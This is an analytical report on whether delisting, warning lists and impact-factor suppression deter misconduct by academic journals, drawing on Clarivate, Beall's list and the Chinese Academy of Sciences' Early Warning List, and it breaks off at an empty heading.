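# Does delisting work as an enforcement tool? Evidence from academic journals and its bearing on AI conduct norms

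## What is delisting, and how is it supposed to change behaviour?

In March 2023 Clarivate removed the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* from Web of Science, its citation index. The journal had been publishing about 1,800 papers a month over the winter. By that summer it was publishing about 200 a month, according to the publishing analyst Petrou (2023).

Delisting means removing an organisation from a list that other people rely on, or adding it to a list of organisations to avoid, as a penalty for its conduct. Unlike a fine or a court order, it doesn't require legal power, only a list that enough people consult, so a company, a professional body or even one individual can try it. Academic publishing has used delisting for more than fifteen years. Governments and buyers have more recently begun to exclude, certify and rate companies that build or use artificial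 intelligence, and the journals' longer record is some guide to what such measures can achieve.

### From a list to changed conduct

Delisting starts when a list-keeper (whoever decides which organisations are on the list) notices that one of them has broken a norm and publishes a decision to remove it. Gatekeepers, who control something the organisation needs, then act on that decision. For instance, a university decides which publications count towards a professor's promotion. The organisation loses authors, customers or standing, and changes its conduct to win them back. Rivals who have watched this may change theirs without being delisted themselves.

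Any of these steps can fail. The list-keeper may never notice the breach, or the gatekeepers may not care about the list. An organisation that loses a great deal may still find it cheaper to close or look for other customers than to reform.

Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* describes the company's procedure. Its editors monitor journals against 24 quality criteria, and since 2023 they have used AI tools to help decide which journals to re-examine first. They also act on outside information. A week after Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks the withdrawal of scientific papers, published an investigation into compulsory citations at the *International Journal of Surgery*, Clarivate put a group of surgery journals on hold. During a hold, Clarivate stops indexing a journal's new articles while it reviews the journal, and marks the journal "on hold"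 in its public list. Most holds last around six weeks. About 85% of the journals put on hold have ended up delisted, so although Clarivate describes a hold as neutral, an author choosing where to submit has good reason to read the label as a warning.

Public bodies also use delisting. In October 2026 the US National Library of Medicine stopped indexing new articles from *Scientific Reports*, the largest journal in its PubMed database (Retraction Watch, *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal*, 2026). The library's policy is to re-evaluate a journal after significant changes, and *Scientific Reports* had grown fast, so the hold does not necessarily mean that anyone suspects misconduct.

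Petrou offers one suggestive case of a publisher learning from a rival's trouble. In September 2022 news broke that the publisher Hindawi would retract about 500 papers. Over the next quarter, output at Frontiers, a publisher with a similar business, fell by 17%, while output at its competitor MDPI grew by 19%. Petrou inferred that Frontiers had deliberately tightened its checks, and Frontiers told him that it was rejecting more papers than ever. But the fall began months before Clarivate delisted any Hindawi journal, so a general fear of scandal explains it at least as well as fear of delisting.

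### What journals stand to lose

When a researcher submits a manuscript to a journal, the editor asks other specialists to judge it, a process called peer review. Journals traditionally earned their money from library subscriptions. Under the newer open-access model, anyone can read the articles free, and many journals charge authors a fee for each article published. These journals earn more with every paper they accept and lose income immediately when authors stop submitting. Petrou estimates that at their peak the open-access publishers MDPI and Frontiers together published about 500,000 papers a year for nearly $1 billion, or roughly $2,000 a paper.

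The fee also gives journals a reason to accept bad papers, since rejecting one means giving up the money. Predatory journals are the extreme case, charging authors while providing little or no peer review. The best-known attempt to name them was a list by Jeffrey Beall.

A citation index is a database that records which articles cite which others. Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus cover only journals that their editors have selected. When Clarivate removed the Elsevier journal *Chemosphere* from Web of Science, it would no longer index the journal's papers, count their citations or give it an impact factor, according to Chemistry World's *High profile chemistry journal removed from Web of Science index*.

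Authors care whether a journal is indexed because their employers do. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. After weighting for the number of researchers in each country, they estimated that about 43% of policies mention journal indexing and about 62% mention the number of publications. Among universities' own policies, 73% in the Global South mention indexing, compared with 11% in the Global North, according to Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions 'rely too much on metrics'*. Removal from an index should therefore hurt a journal most when its authors work at universities in the Global South. Lim and colleagues recorded only whether a policy mentions a criterion, and committees may give it more or less weight than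 the policy suggests.

The impact factor matters for similar reasons. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019), in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, searched the promotion documents of 129 universities in the United States and Canada and found the impact factor or a close equivalent in those of 40% of research-intensive universities. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document. Eugene Garfield, who invented the impact factor, owned the company that first published it systematically in 1975. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, recount his more modest hope that it would help librarians choose journals and help researchers find the right audience.

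The definition, from Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), is a simple ratio:

2025 impact factor = citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024

Suppose that a journal published 100 articles and reviews in those two years, and that papers from 2025 cite them 250 times. Its impact factor is 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5. If its editors press authors to add two references to the journal's recent articles in each of 60 new papers, the 120 extra citations raise the impact factor to 3.7, although other journals cite it no more than before. Citations from a journal to its own articles are called self-citations. Two journals can get the same effect by citing each other at abnormal rates, which Clarivate calls citation stacking.

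The formula can also lower a journal's impact factor when it retracts faulty papers. Since 2025 Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers, but it still counts the papers themselves in the denominator. Without the forced references, if the journal in the example retracts five faulty papers that account for 20 of its 250 citations, its impact factor drops from 2.5 to 2.3.

### Four instruments

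List-keepers in publishing have four main tools, and they differ in what happens to a journal that nobody has looked at yet.

A warning list names the outlets to avoid, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences has done with several MDPI titles. A bad journal can escape it by starting up under a new name, until the list-keeper adds that name too. An approved list includes only outlets that have passed a check. This stops bad journals from escaping by changing their names, but it also shuts out sound journals that are new, small or unknown to the list-keeper. Web of Science and Scopus were built as search tools, but universities that reward only indexed publications have turned them into approved lists.

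Suppression is narrower than delisting. Clarivate withholds a journal's impact factor for one year because its citation patterns are far outside the norm for its field, but the journal stays in the index. Clarivate tells publishers before the annual release, and they can appeal, but only with data. In 2025 it suppressed 20 journals, nearly half of them from well-known publishers (Retraction Watch, 2025). A suppressed journal may also face a full re-evaluation, which can lead to a longer penalty.

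Removal takes a journal off the approved list. Clarivate bars a removed journal from reapplying for two years. Since 2024 it has been willing to shorten the bar, or to keep the journal in the index, if the publisher investigates and corrects its record. Removal can also affect articles already in the index. When Elsevier announced in January 2018 that it would drop 424 journals from Scopus, it planned to delete their older articles as well, according to *Trends in Russian research output indexed in Scopus and Web of Science* (2018). Such deletions would also penalise authors who published there in good faith years earlier.

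### When does breaking the norm stop paying?

A publisher that thinks only of money will compare what it gains from a breach with what it can expect to lose. The breach does not pay when

p × s × R × T > g

Here p is the chance that the list-keeper lists the journal, s is the share of revenue the journal loses once listed, R is its yearly revenue, T is the number of years the listing lasts, and g is the gain from the breach.

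In this invented example, a journal publishes 2,000 papers a year at a fee of $2,000 each, so R is $4 million. Its managers could accept another 500 papers without proper review, for a gain of $1 million. If the chance of removal is 10%, and removal would cost the journal 80% of its revenue for two years, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × $4 million × 2 = $640,000, so the breach is profitable. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss rises to $1.28 million and the breach is no longer profitable. The break-even chance is about 16%.

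Suppression is a much weaker deterrent for the same journal. If a year without an impact factor cost it 30% of its revenue, the total penalty would be $1.2 million, and the list-keeper would have to catch five of every six breaches to deter the managers.

The real values of s and T are easier to estimate than that of p. The journal that Clarivate removed in March 2023 lost almost nine tenths of its monthly papers, which puts s near 0.9 for a journal funded by author fees. For T, one example is Cureus, a Springer Nature medical journal that Clarivate removed on 27 October 2025. It can reapply in October 2027, and since Clarivate publishes impact factors each June, its next one can come in June 2028 at the earliest. For p, the 85% figure for journals on hold is the chance of removal once Clarivate has a concern it considers valid, so it can't be used to estimate how many breaches Clarivate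 never sees.

The condition also assumes that managers know they are breaking a norm and choose to do it, which may often be untrue. Clarivate detects distorted citations by comparing a journal with others in its field, and it reports the result "without accusations of wrongdoing". Larivière and Sugimoto note that a journal's self-citation depends heavily on how specialised it is, so an unusual figure can have an innocent cause. Clarivate delisted Cureus over a standard that the journal had openly published in its aims and scope, which was that reviewers should confirm "the absence of fatal scientific and methodological flaws". Clarivate thought this too low. A threat cannot deter people who do not know that it applies to them, although they can still learn from a listing what the list-keeper expects.

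The formula also leaves out evasion. If authors can take the same weak papers to another journal, the delisted journal bears the full penalty while the conduct continues elsewhere. *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level* (2020) notes that after Elsevier dropped doubtful journals from Scopus, their authors quickly moved to other Scopus journals that could be just as dubious, but it leaves detailed measurement to later work.

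Then there is wrongful listing. List-keepers do make errors, and some are large. Apitz and Nelson (2026), in *SETAC Journals Continue to Demonstrate Strong Impact*, describe how a Clarivate indexing error nearly tripled the impact factor of one environmental journal, to 8.4, for a year. That mistake flattered the journal. A mistake in the other direction does more than hurt an innocent publisher, because it also weakens the deterrent. If honest journals face a chance q of being listed by error, good behaviour saves a journal only the difference between the two risks, and the condition becomes

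(p − q) × s × R × T > g

In the invented example, with p at 20% and q at 5%, the expected loss from cheating falls to 0.15 × $6.4 million = $960,000. Cheating becomes profitable again, even though the list-keeper catches as many cheats as before.

### Reform or shrinkage

A listed journal can respond to the threat of delisting by doing its work better or by publishing fewer papers. The two are easy to confuse because both reduce the number of bad papers in that journal.

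Another set of invented numbers shows why shrinkage and better reviewing need separate treatment. A journal publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 200 are unsound. After a delisting, authors take 800 of those papers elsewhere. If the 800 are a fair cross-section, the journal now publishes 40 unsound papers a year, and the other 160 appear in other journals. If the journal instead keeps its size and its editors review properly, it might also publish only 40 unsound papers. The unsound share stays at 20% in the first case but falls to 4% in the second. Shrinkage could even raise the share, if the careful authors leave first. Evidence of shrinkage is much easier to come by, because anyone can count papers on a website, whereas estimating the unsound share means reading them.

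In practice the two tend to occur together. Clarivate put the Elsevier journal *Heliyon* on hold in September 2024 over concerns about quality. Elsevier's 18-month audit led to more than 650 retractions, and over 1,000 notices once corrections and expressions of concern are included, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026). Clarivate lifted the hold on 14 May 2026. The corrections affected about 3% of everything the journal had published, according to the publisher's own account in *Lessons from a large-scale audit* (Clear, 2026). *Heliyon* also published fewer papers over the same period, according to Retraction Watch's *Mega-journal Heliyon retracts hundreds of papers after internal audit* (2026).

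The audit is evidence of reform, and the threat of removal very probably prompted it, since Elsevier undertook it to support Clarivate's re-evaluation. But retractions correct the past record and are weaker evidence of how editors will treat future manuscripts, especially since Clarivate tells publishers that in most cases it expects retractions before it will lift a hold.

Cureus has announced changes to how it handles future papers. It has raised its stated standard for acceptance, begun to screen every submission for unusual self-citation, and allowed editors to throw out poor peer reviews. These are the journal's own claims, and its publisher wants it back in the index in 2027. The test will be whether its reviewers turn away work they used to let through.

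There may be nothing to reform in a predatory journal. If its whole business is selling publication without review, a list-keeper would be glad to see it close, as long as its customers do not move to another seller.

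## Did lists of predatory journals change where researchers publish?

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term "predatory publisher" and kept a public warning list of them until January 2017. He worked alone and had no say in anyone's promotion or funding, so his list is a good test of what a warning can do by itself.

### How Beall built his list

Beall wrote that his first list, in 2010, had fewer than 20 publishers and that people largely ignored it (Predatory Publishing, *What is Beall's List?*). He moved to a new blog in 2012, and the list grew quickly, from 143 single journals and about 269 publishers that year to 1,294 journals and 1,155 publishers by January 2017 (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2018, *A Walk on the Wild Side*). Listing a publisher in effect listed all its journals, so the number of titles covered was much higher.

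Readers nominated journals in the blog's comments, and Beall assessed them himself. His published criteria drew on two sets of guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which sets standards for publishers and editors. He looked for journals that did no real peer review, advertised fake impact factors or editorial boards, or falsely claimed a link with an institution or place.

Outsiders seldom see a journal's reviews, so Beall often relied on indirect signs. Yeates objects in *After Beall's 'List of predatory publishers'* that many legitimate journals show the same signs. The criteria, taken literally, would classify the student-run *Harvard Educational Review* as predatory, although Beall never listed it. Beall also counted very fast review and poor English against a journal, and he once called Hyderabad one of the most corrupt cities on earth. Yeates found no similar remarks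 in Beall's posts on Russian journals, although plagiarism is a serious problem in Russian academic publishing too.

Still, Beall's list identified bad journals fairly well. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted a fake medical paper with obvious flaws to 304 open-access journals. About half of them accepted it, compared with about 82% of those on the list, as Bagues and colleagues recount. Some of the 18% that rejected it may not have belonged on the list. Publishers could also win removal by arguing their case, as MDPI and Hindawi did.

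Librarians used the list to advise authors and to decide which journals to add to their collections. Some official bodies also relied on it. Yeates reports that the Australian Business Deans Council, whose journal ranking feeds into national research evaluation, dropped a number of journals in 2016 only because they were on Beall's list. In January 2017 Beall deleted the list, blaming pressure from his university.

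### The successors

Other lists soon took the place of Beall's. *Predatory publishing lists* (Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten warning lists, six of which began in 2017 or later. Four of the ten use Beall's list as their main source. One, an anonymous continuation of the original, has grown to 1,362 publishers. The US company Cabells launched a subscriber-only list in June 2017, according to University Affairs' *U.S. company launches a new blacklist of deceptive academic journals*, and it now applies 74 criteria. Government bodies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences run others. Kscien, a non-profit founded by young researchers in Iraq's Kurdistan region, started its list in 2020. A committee of 25 researchers updates it daily, and it is the only one of the ten to use sting operations like Bohannon's. Some of the review's authors belong to Kscien, so their favourable account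 of it should be read with some caution.

Only one of the ten lists, a commercial one, clearly states how a journal can be removed. Six accept appeals, so a publisher can often ask for removal without knowing what it would have to prove. This weakens any incentive to reform, because a journal that improves its reviewing can't tell whether the improvement will be enough to get it removed.

The lists also differ in which journals they include. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, matched the references in 167,727 papers posted on a preprint server in 2025 against lists of suspected predatory journals. Florath then excluded each list in turn and checked whether the remaining evidence still indicated a predatory journal. It did in 98% of matches for one list and in none for another. Matching by name also caused errors. Of the references that the software first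 labelled predatory under its strict test, 19.6% were labelled using evidence about an unrelated outlet.

OpenAlex, an open index of research, decided in October 2026 not to build a warning list and instead lets users filter for journals on approved lists. Jason (2026), in *Trusted journal lists come to OpenAlex*, argues that warning lists are out of date as soon as they appear, attract lawsuits, and do the most harm to small, new and non-English journals.

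### What happened to the journals Beall listed

Richtig, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Predatory journals*, studied all of Beall's list. They took a copy from July 2017, with 1,289 single journals and 1,162 publishers, and followed the links to each website, which gave them 21,735 journal titles. They measured output by counting the identifiers that publishers register for new articles with Crossref, a non-profit registry. They matched 5,155 listed journals to Crossref, and 4,582 of these had registered at least one article, so the trend in output leaves out journals that never registered any.

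The combined output of these journals rose every year from 2011 to 2017, almost the whole time Beall kept his list, and dipped in 2018, after he had closed it. In 2018, half of them published less than the year before and fewer than a third published more. Richtig and colleagues also counted articles in 7,876 journals from the Directory of Open Access Journals, an approved list, and found that output there rose throughout, including in 2018. They conclude that people may overestimate the influence of Beall's list on publishing.

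The timing is the reverse of what a working deterrent would produce, but it is weak evidence either way. Most of these journals were unlisted for most of the period. Beall had listed only 143 single journals in 2012, so the growth includes years before a journal was listed. No new journals were added to the list after July 2017, so the sample could lose journals through closure but couldn't gain any. Such a group tends to shrink eventually, whatever authors think of the journals.

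Other events also affected some publishers around the same time. OMICS, one of the largest publishers on the list, saw its output level off in 2016 and fall after the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company. *Oncotarget*, once the fastest-growing journal on the list, lost submissions after Clarivate suspended it from Web of Science. Frontiers was also on Beall's list, but it faced neither a lawsuit nor a suspension of this kind, and it grew markedly in 2018.

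Researchers also kept citing OMICS journals as the publisher shrank. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* (Watson and Zhang, 2025) counted the articles in 25 medical journals on the OMICS website. Output peaked at 544 articles in 2016 and fell to 298 in 2022. The number of Web of Science articles citing these journals rose from 64 in 2014 to 665 in 2022.

Richtig and colleagues say in their abstract that journals on Beall's list were cited more often when they were in Web of Science (odds ratio 10.7, 95% confidence interval 5.5 to 21.5) or in PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of medical papers (9.4, interval 6.3 to 14.1). But their results section gives the same figures as odds ratios for taking part in Crossref's Cited-by service, through which publishers share reference data. On that reading, the odds of taking part were 10.7 times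 as high for a listed journal in Web of Science as for one outside it.

Of 753 listed journals with usable data, the 300 in PubMed, PubMed Central or Scopus received an average of 4,455 citations each, and the other 453 received 231. Some of that gap must come from size, since journals in the databases may publish more, but the typical article was also cited more often in the journals that Web of Science or PubMed Central covered. Researchers evidently cited articles they found in databases they trusted, even though Beall had warned against the journals.

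Bolshete, Bolshete and Mate tried every link on Beall's list in November and December 2024 for *Persistence and Indexing of Predatory Journals and Publishers*, a follow-up presented in 2025. The websites of 617 of 1,310 journals (47%) and 624 of 1,163 publishers (54%) no longer worked. Of the 693 journals whose websites still worked, 461 had published articles that year, and 154 claimed to be indexed in at least one recognised database. When Richtig and colleagues tried the links in 2018 and 2019, 95% of those for single journals still worked, so most of the closures came well after Beall stopped maintaining the list. Some journals that seemed to have closed may instead have changed their name or web address.

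Neither study can show that the list caused anything. That would require comparing the listed journals with similar ones that Beall had overlooked. Bolshete and colleagues have no comparison group. The directory journals in the 2023 study had passed a check that many of Beall's journals would have failed, so the two groups already differed. Predatory journals also tend to be short-lived, so one would expect many to close with or without a list. Survival is just as hard to interpret, as Bolshete and colleagues acknowledge, because a journal that is still publishing may have reformed or may only look more respectable.

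Moed, Lopez-Illescas and colleagues (2021), in *Journals in Beall’s list perform as a group less well*, came closer to a fair comparison. They matched each of 506 Beall journals that Scopus had covered with another open-access journal, chosen at random from those similar in field, year of entry into Scopus, language and how concentrated their authors were in one country. The ratio of journals that grew significantly to journals that shrank was 2.3 in the Beall group and 2.9 in the matched group. The gap was much wider for citation impact, where the ratio of journals that gained to journals that lost was 0.6 in the Beall group and 2.9 in the matched group.

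Most of the listed journals that Scopus covered were still attracting papers, but those it had never covered did worse. In a sample of 208 such journals from Beall's list, 40% stopped publishing between 2012 and 2020, 25% shrank and 9% grew.

Even the matched comparison can't isolate the effect of the warning. Beall chose journals he thought were bad, and the comparison did not match journals on the quality of their papers. A bad journal might lose citations because readers notice that it is bad, or because they have heard that Beall thinks so. Moed and colleagues think both probably contribute.

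### Why authors used them anyway

Bagues and colleagues surveyed Italian academics who had published in journals on Beall's list, and only 10% of the 584 who replied knew the list existed. About a third had learned of the journal from a colleague, and 27% had answered an e-mail from it. Only 16% had chosen it because they had read articles in it.

Others knew the journal was poor but found it useful. One respondent needed a publication for a promotion round and accepted an offer of fast publication after a conference. Another was ashamed of an article but pointed out that Scopus covered the journal, so the article counted in the national research assessment.

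Academics in Italy need a national qualification to become associate or full professors. Of the 46,244 researchers who took part in the 2012 round, 2,225 had published in at least one journal on Beall's list. Officials gave the committees counts of each applicant's articles in approved outlets. These were journals in Scopus or Web of Science for the sciences, and journals on a national list for the humanities and social sciences. Scopus covered 131 of the 599 Beall journals that applicants had used, and the national list included 213. Together, these journals published over 73% of the applicants' articles in Beall journals. An article in a journal on Beall's list could therefore count in the applicant's favour.

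Bagues and colleagues tested whether such articles helped applicants by relying on the lottery that chose the committee members. Applicants could not pick lenient judges, so any systematic difference between the results of strong and weak committees should come from the committees. About 8% of evaluators resigned after the draw, and because resignation is not random, the estimates use the committees as first drawn. Applicants with articles in Beall journals did better when their evaluators had few publications in leading journals. When the committee's research record was one standard deviation weaker, these applicants' success rate rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to other applicants, or about 18%. In business and economics, the rise was 29 points.

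Bagues and colleagues provide the best causal evidence on why authors use predatory journals, although it concerns the evaluators' expertise and not the effect of Beall's list. On average, applicants with articles in these journals were 3.5 percentage points less likely to succeed than others with similar records. The study can't distinguish whether committees were marking down the journals or had noticed weaker work. Knowing that a journal is bad would not deter an author who expects the committee not to notice, or who only needs the article to count.

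### The Early Warning List in China

On 31 December 2020, the National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences issued its first Early Warning List, which named 65 international journals. The library had already been ranking journals for almost two decades, and more than 500 universities officially recognised its ranking.

In *An Interview with Prof. Dr. Liying Yang* (Miskin, 2023), Yang, who runs the list, described its three warning levels. The highest was for journals that had published work from paper mills, which sell fabricated papers. The middle level was for journals with unreasonable fees, or with low impact and a very high share of Chinese authors. The lowest was for journals whose impact had fallen sharply. Most universities ignored these distinctions and avoided every journal on the list. Yang thinks Beall's list had little effect in China because researchers there already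 aimed for journals in Web of Science or Scopus, and most of Beall's journals were in neither.

The new list affected publishers almost immediately. *An Early Look at the Impact of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (Petrou, 2021) examined the list's first three months. The 65 listed journals were only 0.2% of those in Scopus but had published about 22% of China's papers in fully open-access journals. One of them was *IEEE Access*, a very large engineering journal that drew most of its papers from China. In March 2021 it published 60% fewer papers with China-based authors than a year earlier, and 11% more papers from everywhere else.

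Since both groups of authors were dealing with the same journal, a general loss of reputation would have affected them both. They differed in where they worked, and so in whether their employers were likely to follow the list. In a similar comparison, MDPI's listed journals lost papers from China while its unlisted journals kept gaining them.

The 60% probably overstates the list's own effect. The impact factor of *IEEE Access* had dropped from 4.1 to 3.7 the previous summer, and Chinese authors, who are unusually sensitive to that number, had already begun to leave. The list sped up the decline, but three months of data are not enough to separate the two causes. Still, one warning can cost a journal 70 million yuan (about $10 million) a year, according to Caixin Global's *The Chinese Scholars Taking On Fraud in Academic Journals* (2023), and Yang's team had not expected such a large effect.

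*Do Changes in Journal Rank Influence Publication Output?*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, provides more formal evidence. It uses difference-in-differences on data from 2015 to 2019 to compare journals whose rank changed with journals whose rank stayed the same, before and after the change. The journals with a new rank then published significantly fewer papers by Chinese researchers relative to the others. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This is doubtful here, because a journal's rank often drops when its citations do, and researchers may be reacting to the citations. The data also end before the Early Warning List began, so the study supports the idea that official lists steer Chinese researchers but does not measure the effect of the Early Warning List.

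Researchers say they pay attention to the early warning list. Liang and Leng (2023), in *Establishment of an early warning list of SCI-indexed international journals*, surveyed 424 specialists in treating burns. About 77% knew of the list, although only 27% knew which journals were on it. About 39% said they would not consider a listed journal, and 48% said the list would affect their choice to some extent. These are stated intentions in one branch of medicine, but awareness was much higher than among Italian authors, 10% of whom had heard of Beall's list.

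The Early Warning List had shrunk to 28 journals by the time of Yang's interview. The library had begun showing publishers its data before release, and some publishers persuaded it to remove journals. One journal's impact had dropped because a merger had left it with a backlog of papers, so Yang's team agreed not to list it the following year. The smaller number could also reflect leniency. A reader's comment under the interview quotes a blog post saying that six Hindawi journals came off the list in January 2023. That was only months after the news of Hindawi's mass retractions.

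### Does a warning need a gatekeeper?

The contrast between Beall's list and the Chinese library's fits the idea that a warning changes little unless a gatekeeper acts on it. The share of revenue that a journal loses once listed, s in the previous section's deterrence condition, seems to have been small for Beall journals that Scopus still covered, since more of them grew than shrank. A journal that depended on Chinese authors could lose a large share within three months.

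The two lists also differed in that Beall mostly listed obscure journals, while the Chinese library mostly listed successful ones, which have more Chinese authors to lose. *What makes a journal questionable?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports that many of the library's choices rank highly by impact factor. According to a comment under Petrou's article, only one of the first 65 was also on Cabells' list. Chinese authors also knew about the library's list, and no available study separates the effect of knowing about a list from the effect of an employer's rule. The two are closely linked, since researchers have good reason to learn about a list that their university uses.

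Beall's list may have worked through gatekeepers too. Moed and colleagues report that Scopus stopped covering 105 of the listed journals at the end of 2016. According to *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level*, the number of papers in one group of suspect Scopus journals fell in 2017 because Scopus had delisted 140 journals. Nobody has shown that Scopus acted because of Beall. If it did, his warning reached authors through an index their employers already trusted, much as it did through the Australian deans.

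Gatekeepers can also apply a list more broadly than its keeper intended. Yang told Miskin that some Chinese hospitals had published much longer lists, a few of which covered every journal from a publisher, and she called this unreasonable. The library has since dropped its three warning levels, which universities had ignored. Gatekeepers can also act against journals without a finding of misconduct. According to Zhang (2026), in *Chinese Academy of Sciences to Stop Paying Publication Fees*, researchers at the academy said in February 2026 that it planned to stop paying publication fees for more than 30 open-access journals. The journals included *Nature Communications* and *Science Advances*, which few people would call predatory.

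## Did suppressing impact factors stop citation manipulation?

A warning list changes little until universities act on it. Suppression skips that step, because Clarivate publishes the impact factor that many universities use and can withhold it. The impact factor's publishers have suppressed a small number of journals every year since 2005, according to *The positive case for suppression* by Web of Science's editor-in-chief (Quaderi, 2020).

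### How citations inflate an impact factor

Some self-citation is normal, especially in a specialised journal. Heneberg (2016), in *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking*, describes an analysis of 5,876 science journals from 2002. The median self-citation rate was 9%, and 82% of the journals had rates of 20% or less.

Self-citations also tend to come early. Heneberg found that in 20 leading multidisciplinary journals, almost half of the self-citations over eight years came in the first two years after publication, the years the impact factor counts. Citations from other journals peaked a little later and faded more slowly.

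In the invented example from the first section, forced references raised a journal's impact factor from 2.5 to 3.7. If the journal had no other self-citations, the forced references made up 120 of its 370 citations, a self-citation rate of 32%.

If self-citations make up a fraction h of the counted citations, they multiply a journal's published impact factor by 1 ÷ (1 − h). At the median rate of 9%, they raise it by about a tenth, and at 50% they double it. The highest rate in Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) is 92%, for the journal *Media Education*, which multiplies its impact factor by 12.5.

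Editors can get citations to their own journals by asking authors for them. Heneberg describes a survey of 6,672 researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. Respondents identified 175 of 832 journals as having pressed authors to cite the journal without saying what the manuscript lacked. Only 11% of the authors who received such a request resisted it.

In citation stacking, a donor journal supplies the citations and a recipient journal benefits. Heneberg found three Romanian physics journals that cited themselves at low to moderate rates, so they would have passed a check on self-citation alone. But together they supplied 56%, 65% and 63% of the citations counted in their respective impact factors.

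A small share of a large donor journal's citations can make up a large share of a small recipient's. According to Clarivate's *Title Suppressions* (2024), the Elsevier journal *Resources Policy* supplied 32% of the counted citations of one small economics journal and 26% of another's. Elsevier told Retraction Watch (2024) that these were only 0.6% of the citations in *Resources Policy*.

### How Clarivate decides

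For self-citation, Clarivate looks at the share of a journal's counted citations that come from the journal itself and the share of its references that are to its own articles. It also calculates how much the journal's rank in its subject would change without self-citations. For stacking, it looks at what share of the citations the recipient received came from the donor, and how concentrated those citations are in the two counted years. It also looks for articles that cite little besides the other journal. New journals are exempt from the stacking rule because all their papers are recent.

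Until 2020 Clarivate looked for extreme outliers across the whole set of journals. Since then it has compared each journal with others in its subject, which takes into account that self-citation is common in some fields.

Suppression lasts a year, and the journal gets a new impact factor in a later edition once the abnormal pattern has gone. In 2020 two publishers won appeals by supplying data that explained the pattern. *Truly devastating* (Retraction Watch, 2023) reports that ICE Publishing lost its appeal in 2023 after arguing that its case involved a single paper that two delisted journals had cited.

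Clarivate says it does not presume a motive. Quaderi reasons that abnormal citations distort the picture of a journal's influence whatever their cause, and that suppression is meant to keep that picture accurate, not to punish. This approach is also practical, because Clarivate could rarely prove what an editor intended.

The drawback is that a journal can lose its impact factor because of what other people wrote. Clarivate suppressed the Serbian journal *Genetika* in 2023 for citation stacking. The president of the society behind it told Retraction Watch that the decision was "truly devastating" and that the editors had never heard of the journal citing them. The editors had offered to retract 32 suspicious papers and bar the authors involved. The offer suggests that *Genetika* had let poor papers through, which is a different failing from trading citations.

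A penalty that falls on cited journals regardless of fault gives them only a weak incentive, because an editor can't control who cites the journal. In the first section's terms, it raises q, the chance that an honest journal is penalised. The editor of *Climate Change Economics*, which received 27% of its counted citations from one environmental journal, told Retraction Watch that links to natural science were important and that the journal would not change its citation policies. Editors have more control over self-citation. After a suppression for self-citation in 2025, the editor of the *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering* promised stricter checks on citations, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

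### What the yearly counts show

Slides from a Clarivate training session put the 2026 figure at 8 journals (Delgado, 2026, *Edición de 2026 del Journal Citation Reports*), and Quaderi gave the same number that month in an interview with the newspaper China Science Daily (2026).

| Edition | Journals suppressed | Journals covered | Suppressed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | just over 12,000 | about 27 |
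| 2021 | 10 | – | – |
| 2022 | 3 | – | – |
| 2023 | 4 | – | – |
| 2024 | 17 | 21,848 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 20 | 22,249 | 9.0 |
| 2026 | 8 | 22,643 | 3.5 |

The coverage figures come from Quaderi for 2020, the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP for 2024, a Clarivate press release (2025) for 2025, and Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) for the latest edition.

The high count in 2020 coincided with the new method. In 2018, under the old method, Clarivate suppressed 20 journals, 14 of them for self-citation, according to the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2018). We would expect a stricter test to catch a backlog of offenders in its first year and fewer afterwards, and the count did fall after 2020. But it would also have fallen if editors had learned to stay just inside the new limits, and we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

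Clarivate attributed part of the rise in 2024 to wider coverage, since that year's edition added 7,200 journals from its indexes of emerging sources and of the arts and humanities. These additions enlarged the edition by about half, from the roughly 14,600 journals it would otherwise have covered. At an unchanged rate of suppression, the 4 cases in 2023 would have risen to 6 in 2024, but there were 17. The added journals would have to be much more prone to abnormal citation than the others to account for the rest.

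The timing complicates the explanation further, because Clarivate had already given impact factors to 9,136 more titles in 2023, when it suppressed only four. According to Delgado's slides, journals in the emerging sources index first received percentiles and quartiles based on their impact factors in 2024. Clarivate judges self-citation partly by how far it moves a journal's rank, so these journals may have been harder to suppress before they were ranked. If so, the larger set of journals would be a better explanation for 2024 than for 2023, although Clarivate has not given this as the reason.

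Suppressions for stacking can also be clustered, because one discovery could add several linked journals at once. Eleven of the 17 suppressions in 2024 were for stacking, and they involved only four groups of linked journals. In 2025, suppressions for stacking fell to four, while those for self-citation rose from 6 to 16. Coverage grew by less than 2% that year and by about the same in 2026, when total suppressions fell by more than half, so wider coverage can't explain the changes in either year.

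The totals are too small and too dependent on Clarivate's methods to measure how much manipulation there is. They also exclude journals that Clarivate has removed from the index, including 50 in March 2023, some of which might otherwise have had their impact factors suppressed.

### Did the suppressed journals change?

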